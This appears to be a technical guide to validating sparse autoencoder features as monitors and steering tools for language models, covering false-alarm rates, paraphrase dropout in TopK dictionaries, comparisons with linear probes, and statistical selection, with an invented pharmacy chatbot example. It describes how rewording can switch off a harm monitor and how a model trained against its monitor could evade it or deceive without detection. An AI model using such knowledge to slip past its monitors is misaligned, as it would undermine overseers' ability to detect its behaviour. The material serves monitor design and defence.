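| Gradient attribution | Effect of a small edit on an answer's probability | GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Right sign for 91 to 97% of ablations that had an effect | Whether low attributions for other outputs predict containment |
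| Crowding | Strength needed to raise refusals | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B | Correlations of −0.29 to −0.55 in most Gemma layers, about −0.2 on Llama, none among Qwen features that worked | Side effects at the strength each feature needs |
| Crowding | Number of later features changed | GPT-2 | Correlation of 0.466 at a fixed strength | Whether these changes affect behaviour |
| Duan's combined predictors | Consistency and side effects per unit of effect | GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | 26% fewer side effects in the top group than in the bottom group on Llama, 13% on GPT-2, 4% on Gemma, no clear difference on Pythia | Behavioural side effects, and steering on every token of an answer |

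## Extra tests for a feature used as a monitor

A monitor should have few misses (harmful cases it fails to flag) and few false alarms (harmless cases it flags). It only reads the feature's value, so adding the feature's direction doesn't need to change the output.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

If a share π of all cases is harmful, and the monitor goes off on a share d of harmful cases and a share f of harmless ones, then

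share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Ten million conversations contain 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also goes off on about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 90 of 10,090 alarms (0.9%) are real. Perfect detection would raise this to just 1.0%, while a lower false-alarm rate helps much more:

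| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 90% |

Showing that a monitor has such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless text. By the 3/N rule, 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm would bound the rate below 0.001%. Research datasets are usually far smaller. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts and sets its threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but at a 5% rate, only about one alarm in 5,600 would be real in the example above.

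A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and 0.1% of harmless conversations score higher than every harmful one while the rest score lower. The AUC is 0.999, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful conversation also flags that 0.1% of harmless ones, so at most 1% of alarms are real.

A second check can make a noisy monitor useful. If a slower classifier dismissed 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept 95% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 86 real ones would remain. This works only if the classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the feature. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that Anthropic has developed cascades of classifiers for production use and combined classifiers with linear probes.

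### How rewording can switch a feature off

A feature's top examples show where it is active, but not how much similar text it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts that resembled a feature's examples, then measured the feature's sensitivity by checking whether it was active on them. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to activate, and human raters confirmed that the missed texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE variants.

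Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested paraphrases, a narrower kind of change. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active on a paraphrase of a text that activates it.

In a TopK SAE, a feature's recorded value can fall to zero even when its score barely changes, because only the k highest-scoring features stay active. Suppose k = 3 and a text gives four features the scores 5.2, 3.8, 2.1 and 2.0. The third feature is active with a value of 2.1. If rewording the text lowers that feature's score to 2.05 and raises the fourth feature's score to 2.10, the two switch places and the first of them is recorded as zero. A monitor that reads this value would no longer detect the concept. The ReLU step can also remove a feature if its score is zero or negative after rewording.

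Features near the cutoff dropped out most often. When Huang and colleagues divided active features into eight equal groups by distance above the cutoff, 94% of the nearest group dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6% of the farthest. These rates imply an AUC of about 0.90 for predicting dropouts from distance, but the paper reports 0.73 for the same layer. The two analyses probably count dropouts differently, though both clearly show the trend.

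Low sensitivity was mostly confined to rarer features. In layer 8 of GPT-2, features with a density between 0.5% and 5% had a sensitivity of 0.650 in a dictionary of 3,072 features with k = 32, and 0.585 in one of 12,288 with k = 128. Features active at least half the time had sensitivities of 0.998 and 0.956, respectively.

Huang and colleagues trained dictionaries with every combination of three sizes and three values of k to find out whether dictionary size or k was responsible. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, while size made almost no difference. A larger k also improved reconstruction, so an engineer who chose k by reconstruction error would pick the less reliable dictionary. The decline with size that Tian and colleagues found may have another cause, such as absorption.

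We can't predict from these numbers how often a particular monitor will miss what it should detect. The 0.5% lower limit excluded about 8,800 of the 11,900 live features in the largest dictionary, and a feature for a rare kind of harm would probably be among them. The study also averaged the activations over all tokens in a text before running the SAE, while a monitor normally processes each token separately. Sensitivity also varied with the text, from 0.585 on one set of paraphrases to 0.467 on another for the same dictionaries.

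### Repairing the dictionary

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a loss to SAE training that compares each text with its paraphrase. If a feature is active on the original, the loss pushes its score on the paraphrase above those of the features just below the cutoff. On 856 new texts, this raised the sensitivity of the rarer features from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff instead quadrupled the reconstruction error and reduced the share of live features from 97% to 73%.

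The repair may not help with other models. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 it went from 0.647 to 0.639, which is within the noise. Even on GPT-2, the rarer features still failed to activate on almost half of the new paraphrases.

An engineer who only needs a monitor may be able to avoid the effect of other features by reading the encoder's score for the feature before the TopK step. This score doesn't depend on the other features, so a small change in one of them can't set it to zero. The study doesn't report a test of this, and the engineer would need to measure the false-alarm rate again, because TopK also removes many weak, irrelevant signals.

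### A paraphrase test to run on a candidate

1. Collect at least 200 texts that contain the concept, chosen without looking at the feature.
2. Have a language model write three paraphrases of each, with the same meaning and similar length but different words and sentence structure.
3. Read the paraphrases and discard any that change the meaning. Huang and colleagues kept 295 paraphrases of 150 texts.
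4. Run the originals and paraphrases through the monitor exactly as it will operate, with the same chat format, threshold and way of combining tokens.
5. Compare the detection rates on the originals and the paraphrases.
6. Shuffle the words of each original and run the monitor again. If it still goes off, the feature probably responds to individual words.

The comparison in step 5 should include the originals that the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 originals, 80% of the paraphrases of those 90, and 60% of the paraphrases of the other 10. Its detection rate on paraphrases is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%. Testing only paraphrases of the originals it caught would exaggerate how much rewording reduces detection, because some of those originals were only just above the threshold.

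Paraphrases of one text are not independent evidence. If the monitor gives the same result on every paraphrase of a text, a detection rate of 80% on 200 originals has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, however many paraphrases are added. If the engineer uses some texts to choose the threshold and the rest to test the monitor, all versions of a text should stay in the same group, as in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*.

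The test should also include any other forms of input the monitor will have to handle, such as other languages. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

### Features that follow tokens instead of the concept

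A feature that responds to a particular word or format can look like a detector of a concept if that word or format usually occurs with the concept. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark feature, because only their harmless prompts contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82. It mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation, and the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop.

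Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a way to look for such features without labelled examples. It measures how widely the influence on a feature is spread over the tokens in a text. For each token, the method takes the gradient of the feature's value with respect to the token's input vector and squares the gradient's length. It then divides each result by the sum over all tokens to get shares that add up to 1. The nonlocality is the entropy of these shares in bits, which is 0 if one token has all the influence and rises as the influence spreads. The method averages this entropy over the feature's 32 strongest activations, using the 128 tokens up to and including each one. In layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a feature for the name "Robert" was near the bottom of the range, while one for expressions of uncertainty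 scored 5.0 bits.

Lin and colleagues compared nonlocality with a direct test on 100 features that looked related to reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For the direct test, they inserted each feature's typical trigger words into passages with no reasoning and measured how much the feature's value rose. When a word-driven feature and a context-dependent feature were paired at random, the context-dependent one had higher nonlocality 73 to 84% of the time. Features with higher nonlocality also tended to hold up better under paraphrasing, but the correlation was only 0.27.

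That is good enough for deciding which candidates to examine first, but too weak for rejecting one. In one layer, the averages differed only slightly, at 4.19 bits for word-driven features and 4.71 for context-dependent ones. Inserting the trigger words into harmless text and counting the false alarms is a better test of a single candidate.

Nonlocality helped to show that a set of features for defending against jailbreaks was misleading. An existing method had selected 25 features by comparing harmful requests with disguised versions of the same requests. Of these, 21 had a nonlocality of zero because they were active almost only on the first token of an undisguised request. Steering with these 21 raised the share of disguised attacks that the model resisted from 51% to 91%, while steering with the other four had no benefit. The 21 features were therefore useful for control, but they would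 make a terrible monitor for harmful intent because they were inactive on the disguised requests and would probably be active at the start of harmless ones.

Formatting can be just as misleading. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 3 1B that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. For most of the leading features, the tokens promoted by the feature's direction included digits, capital letters or fragments of Unicode. This is weak evidence about a monitor, since what a feature promotes can differ from what activates it, but the activation values also suggest sensitivity to format. Feature 547 averaged 23.1 on test prompts and 15.9 on ordinary ones. But when the researchers varied format and purpose separately, it averaged 46.6 on one group of casually worded ordinary prompts and 1.6 on tests in benchmark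 format.

Only one leading feature, number 15800, had a clear meaning. It promoted words for "statement" in several languages. It averaged 12.3 on tests in benchmark format but 0.04 on casually worded ones, so a monitor based on it would miss the casual tests. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory, and it covers only one small model.

### SAE features against linear probes

The natural alternative to monitoring a feature is a linear probe trained on the model's raw activations. Training the probe requires labelled examples of the concept, but an engineer will usually have some already because any serious test of a feature requires them too.

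Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Their SAE probes were classifiers that used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers picked the best method on validation data and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results. SAE probes were picked on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also didn't help on average when there was little training data, when one class was rare or when many labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, ordinary logistic regression generalised better than SAE probes.

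Most of these comparisons used only the last token, while a monitor usually has to process a whole conversation. When the SAE probe could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, it beat a last-token linear probe on 19.6% of tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% after the researchers added a linear probe that learned which tokens to weigh most. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a recurring pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

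Smith and colleagues tested the detection of harmful intent in prompts to a chat model, a task much closer to real monitoring. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, and included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to put it in capitals. The linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training data, while classifiers with about 20 features fitted it well but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. SAE features did give the linear probe some help, because the researchers had used them to find and remove misleading patterns in the data.

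One reason for the gap is that the SAE loses some of the information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC on new jailbreaks fell by 0.04 to 0.05. The loss can be much larger for other concepts. For a probe that detects reward hacking in code, Tiwari and colleagues found that the reconstruction carried 26% of the signal. The other 74% was in the reconstruction error, which no combination of that dictionary's features could recover directly.

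Later evidence is mixed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that, on a set of images, a linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.998 and combinations of SAE features reached at most 0.897, though the linear classifier had more supervision. It also warns that a detector with few false alarms on unfamiliar inputs can still have many misses on familiar ones.

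SAE features have a clearer advantage when nobody has examples of the harm. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains detectors only on safe text to flag anything unusual. For one such method, using SAE features instead of raw activations raised the average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. The gain is substantial, but a detector with an AUC of 0.806 would still raise far too many false alarms to be used for rare harms without a second check.

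Features can also help when the labels are systematically wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than the linear probe did, though the two were about equally accurate across all sentences.

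Linear probes can also perform poorly on unfamiliar text. Nayan and colleagues report that a probe for detecting test prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on altered prompts that lowered the model's own accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, but the alterations only added instructions before or after the question. When format and purpose varied separately, the best simple probes in ten Gemma models reached AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.75. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes complement other classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, but both still have difficulty when the type of input changes.

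If labelled examples exist, an engineer should train a linear probe and use the feature as the main alarm only if it does better than the probe on new kinds of text. The feature may still be worth keeping as a second signal, or to find out what the probe is responding to.

### When a good readout has little to do with behaviour

A monitor can be accurate without reading anything the model uses. If two activation coordinates always rise and fall together and the model uses only the second, a probe that reads the first is just as accurate as one that reads the second.

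Tiwari and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiment on deceptive answers. Their probe separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98, but ablating the 16 features most closely aligned with it changed only 6% of the model's answers. Ablating features that ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and effect on the answer changed about twice as many answers, although it removed less than half as much of the activation.

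Completely removing the probe's direction changed 18% of answers, so the direction did affect the model's output. Choosing features only by their alignment with the probe failed because it ignores how active they are. When the researchers took activity into account, ablating 16 features changed 17.6% of answers. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour therefore shouldn't simply ablate the features that a good probe relies on most.

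This gap is often harmless for an alarm about the user's intentions. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whether the model refuses or complies, so the alarm should go off either way. A feature that determined the model's answer might even be worse, because it could fail to activate when the model refused.

Whether a feature helps cause a behaviour or only accompanies it matters more when the monitor is meant to detect the model's own behaviour, such as deception. A feature that only accompanies deception may stop doing so after further training, or when the model deceives in a new way. If the feature also helps cause the deception, we have some reason to expect the two to change together, though the model might still deceive without using the feature.

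Training a model against its monitor makes this problem more serious. If the behaviour doesn't depend on the feature, training can lower the feature's value without changing the behaviour. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls robustness to models that deliberately evade monitoring an open question, particularly when developers use probe scores for optimisation. Developers who do this should keep some behavioural tests out of the training, because a falling score could mean either that the behaviour has become rarer or that the monitor has stopped detecting it.

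## Setting thresholds and making the decision, with a worked case

An engineer who has run these tests has several scores for each candidate feature and must use them to decide whether the feature is trustworthy enough for a particular use. As with side effects, averaging the scores could hide a serious failure, so each test needs its own threshold, and a feature has to pass every test that its intended use depends on.

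Running the quick tests first saves time, but every test rejects some good features by mistake. If five independent tests each wrongly reject 10% of good features, only 59% survive all five. The early tests should therefore use lenient thresholds, with strict ones reserved for the final trial.

### Fixing thresholds before looking

Someone who sets a threshold after seeing the scores can set it just low enough for a favourite feature to pass. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of feature absorption, guarded against this by defining the possible outcomes before testing a proposed proxy measure. A correlation of −0.6 or lower would be a pass, anything above −0.3 a failure, and anything in between a partial result. A dated amendment later added a test on two models, before any measurement on the larger one. The paper reports that the proxy failed on both.

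A threshold can also be so strict that nothing passes, and trying it on pilot data reveals this early. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) allowed the SAE's reconstruction error to shift the model's output probabilities by a KL divergence of at most 0.02. For one candidate pair of features in Gemma 2, the model answered 125 of 128 inputs correctly, but none met this limit, so there were no inputs left to test.

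It also helps to know how much the result depends on the exact threshold. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* varied the thresholds for all three of its criteria together, in steps from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and counted the passing features at each step.

### Why the best of 300 candidates looks better than it is

Suppose an engineer tests steering with 300 features on 100 prompts each, and every feature has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each measured rate is 5 percentage points. The highest of the 300 measured rates is on average 2.88 standard errors above the mean, so the top feature will appear to succeed about 64% of the time. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval would be 55 to 73%, which excludes the true rate.

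Real features differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true rates and measurement errors are both roughly normal, the genuine share is

variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of measurement errors)

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winning feature will score about 70% on average, but its true rate will be about 60%. With 1,000 prompts per feature, it would score about 65% and its true rate would be about 64%.

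Statisticians have the same problem when they choose among predictive models. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, note that the bias grows with the number of candidates but can be negligible when one candidate is much better than the rest.

The simplest remedy is to test the winning feature again on new data, because the luck that made it win won't carry over. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also keeps the chosen feature and its activation cutoff fixed on held-out data. The confirmation data must not be used for selection. If the winning feature fails and the engineer tries the next ten on the same data, the best of those ten will again look better than it is.

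### Limiting false discoveries

If you test 300 useless features at a 5% false-positive rate, about 15 will pass. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by 300. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted features.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues use, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, where m is the number of candidates and q is the tolerated false discovery rate, and accepts the first k features. With 300 candidates and q = 0.1, it can accept exactly ten features only if the tenth p-value is at most 0.0033. The procedure assumes valid p-values that are independent or positively related.

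Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, which are designed for correlated features:

1. Create an artificial copy of each feature's activation values. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, but contain no extra information about the labels.
2. Train one classifier on the originals and copies together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the size of the original's weight minus the size of the copy's weight.

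A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many false positives have W at or above t. The procedure picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of a Pythia-70M dictionary, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. At q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features.

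The 10% guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of those 129 could be false, contrary to what the paper suggests. The guarantee also depends on good copies, and Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although SAE activations are never negative and mostly zero.

The result also does not show that the other 383 features are noise. The method limits false positives but not false negatives, and it can reject an informative feature if another one carries the same information. It tests only for association, so a selected feature may be useless for steering.

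### Stopping a trial early

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the engineer fixed the number of prompts in advance. Checking after every 100 prompts and stopping at the first good result makes it more likely that the result is due to chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences, which give an interval at every sample size. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, every one of them contains the true value.

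In the simplest version, the half-width after n samples is

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

After 1,000 samples this is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of interval with a fixed sample size.

A more efficient version works like a betting game. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method rules out any value for which this happens. In one experiment, Asiaee tested whether a group of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 accounted for at least 90% of a behaviour. The betting method needed 102 samples to establish that they did, while the simple method needed 1,875.

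Both versions assume a score between 0 and 1, random sampling from a stated set of prompts and interventions, and a single quantity chosen in advance. An engineer with K candidates can divide the 5% by K. Asiaee points out that the method can't show whether the score measures the right thing.

### Published pass rules

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete set of rules. They used an SAE with a dictionary of 1,024 features to study a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They split a million events into separate sets for training the SAE (75%), checking reconstruction (10%), finding candidates (7%), confirming them (6%) and testing interventions (2%).

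| Check | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Association | The feature separates two kinds of event with an AUC of at least 0.75 |
| Selectivity | It still separates them after matching on brightness, number of light pulses and other possible confounders |
| Causal effect | Removing it changes the output by a fixed minimum, and by at least two standard deviations more than removing 20 control features |

Feature 640, which responds to bright events with little noise, had an AUC of 0.911 on the confirmation data. Removing it changed the error in the estimated direction by only 0.03 degrees, about the same as removing controls. The researchers then trained a second output module on the same activations to predict the size of that error. Removing feature 640 raised the predicted error by about 36%. The feature therefore passed the causal test for the error prediction but failed it for the direction estimate.

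Under the control rule, a useless feature still has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 controls, so an engineer who tests many features needs more controls or a correction for multiple tests.

Rejecting worthless features is also not enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a rule that accepts a feature if a particular next token is more than four times as common where the feature is active as in the text overall. The rule rejected all 16 artificial null features. But when the researchers ablated strongly associated features on separate data, only 45% had the expected effect on that token, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The association was informative, but more than half of the accepted features lacked support for the causal claim.

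Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the claim it is meant to support:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The description is right | Selected activating examples | Correct predictions on new positive and negative examples | Tests with near misses and similar features |
| The feature predicts something | Correlation in the training data | Good results on new data against a baseline | Tests on other kinds of data, with checks for confounding and leakage |
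| The model uses the feature | Behaviour changes without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways |
| The feature controls a task | A few successful examples | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Equally tuned alternatives, with side effects and robustness measured |

The table contains no numerical thresholds, so an engineer still has to choose those.

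### A worked case

This case and all its numbers are invented. A pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on an open model with nine billion parameters. The chain wants an alarm that goes off when a user asks about medicine doses, and it wants the chatbot to refer that user to a pharmacist. About 1,000 of the chatbot's 100,000 monthly conversations include a dosing question.

The engineer writes down these thresholds before looking at any scores:

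| Test | Threshold | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | Active in at least 32 documents and on at most 10% of tokens | Convention |
| Retraining | A match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in 3 of 3 reruns | Convention |
| Alarm: false alarms | At most 0.5% | Staff can read 1,500 alarms a month, which leaves room for 500 false ones |
| Alarm: detection | At least 85%, and 80% after rewording | Judgement |
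| Alarm: comparison | Catches more reworded questions than a linear probe | Judgement |
| Steering: referrals of dosing questions | Up by at least 30 points | Judgement |
| Steering: referrals of other questions | Up by at most 3 points | Judgement |
| Steering: mathematics | Down by at most 2 points | Judgement |

For the percentage limits, the less favourable end of the 95% interval has to pass.

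The engineer searches the dictionary's explanations for mentions of medicines, doses and referrals, and finds 300 candidates. The activity test leaves 262, and retraining leaves 171. The engineer tests all 171 as alarms on the selection data and picks feature A, which catches 190 of 200 dosing questions (95%). For steering, the engineer uses gradient attribution to narrow the 171 to 20, then tries each at three strengths on 100 prompts. Feature B does best, raising referrals from 22% to 71% at strength 6.

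The engineer then tests both features on new data. With its activation cutoff unchanged, feature A detects 368 of 400 dosing questions (92%, lower bound 89%) and 344 of 400 reworded ones (86%, lower bound 82%). It also activates in 31 of 10,000 other conversations (0.31%, upper bound 0.44%). At the same false-alarm rate, a linear probe detects 331 of the 400 reworded questions. In a typical month, feature A would raise about 920 real alarms and 307 false ones, so 75% of its alarms would be real. It passes as a monitor. Probes have more often done better in published comparisons, so the engineer shouldn't expect features to beat them in general.

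Feature A fails for steering because amplifying it raises referrals only from 22% to 26%. It detects dosing questions but has little influence on the answer.

Feature B goes through a full trial with 400 dosing questions, 1,000 other questions and 1,000 mathematics problems:

| Setting | Dosing questions referred | Other questions referred | Mathematics correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 22% | 2% | 70% |
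| Feature B, strength 4 | 43% | 4% | 69% |
| Feature B, strength 6 | 60% | 11% | 67% |
| Feature B, strength 8 | 73% | 24% | 61% |
| System prompt | 81% | 3% | 70% |

At strength 6, feature B's referral rate is 60% on the new data, compared with 71% when the engineer selected it. It still steers well, but it sends too many other users to the pharmacist and lowers the mathematics score too much. At strength 4, the referral rate rises by only 21 points. Feature B therefore has no usable strength. Strength 6 could pass only if the chain accepted an increase of more than 9 points in unnecessary referrals and a loss of more than 3 points in mathematics.

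The system prompt passes. It adds 15 referrals of other questions and removes 5, a net increase of 1 point, with an upper bound of 1.9 points. In mathematics, 25 right answers become wrong and 25 wrong answers become right, so there is no net loss, and the upper bound on the loss is 1.4 points.

The engineer could also apply feature B only when feature A goes off. That would steer just 0.31% of the other conversations, so almost all the side effects should disappear. But if feature B worked equally well on the questions that feature A catches, steering at strength 8 would refer only about 69% of dosing questions, still fewer than the system prompt does. The chain therefore uses feature A as the alarm and the system prompt for referrals, and drops feature B.

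### What to record and when to retest

Another engineer should be able to repeat the decision from the record:

- the exact model checkpoint, dictionary file, layer and feature number
- the activation cutoff, or the steering formula, strength and tokens it applies to
- the thresholds, with the dates of any changes
- the prompts in each data set and how the engineer sampled them
- every candidate tested, including those that failed
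- how often the engineer checked the results before stopping

Bal recommends using fixed software versions and storing file hashes, short codes that reveal any change to a file. Results can still differ slightly between computers, so Bal accepts relative differences of up to 0.01% and allows counts that are sensitive to rounding to differ by one.

A new model checkpoint requires a retest even if the dictionary stays the same. In the neutrino model, fine-tuning reduced the variance in total brightness that a linear probe could explain from 99.7% to 96.0%.

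**A retrained SAE** has new feature numbers, so the engineer has to find the matching feature and then repeat the tests. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a counterpart of feature 640 with all four seeds, but it passed their validation rules with only three. Their feature for noisy events passed with only one.

A new kind of input, such as another language or voice transcripts, requires new labelled examples. Controlled changes to existing inputs also help test a feature's label. When the neutrino researchers added artificial noise pulses to events, the noise feature's activation rose and feature 640's fell, as expected from the features' labels.

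### When to use a probe, a prompt or fine-tuning

A linear probe is still the default for detecting a known concept, and the neutrino study further supports that choice. A probe separated events with large direction errors from those with small ones with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the validation rules for this task.

To change a model's behaviour, an engineer should try a prompt first. If that fails, dense steering is usually worth trying before an SAE feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark on controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in, where dense steering scored 84.5 and SAE-based steering scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

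Fine-tuning makes sense when prompts are too weak or users can easily override them, and there are enough examples of the desired behaviour. It needs the same trial for side effects. Because it creates a new checkpoint, any feature or probe already used as a monitor also needs retesting.

An SAE is most useful when nobody yet knows what to look for, or when one dictionary can serve many different questions.
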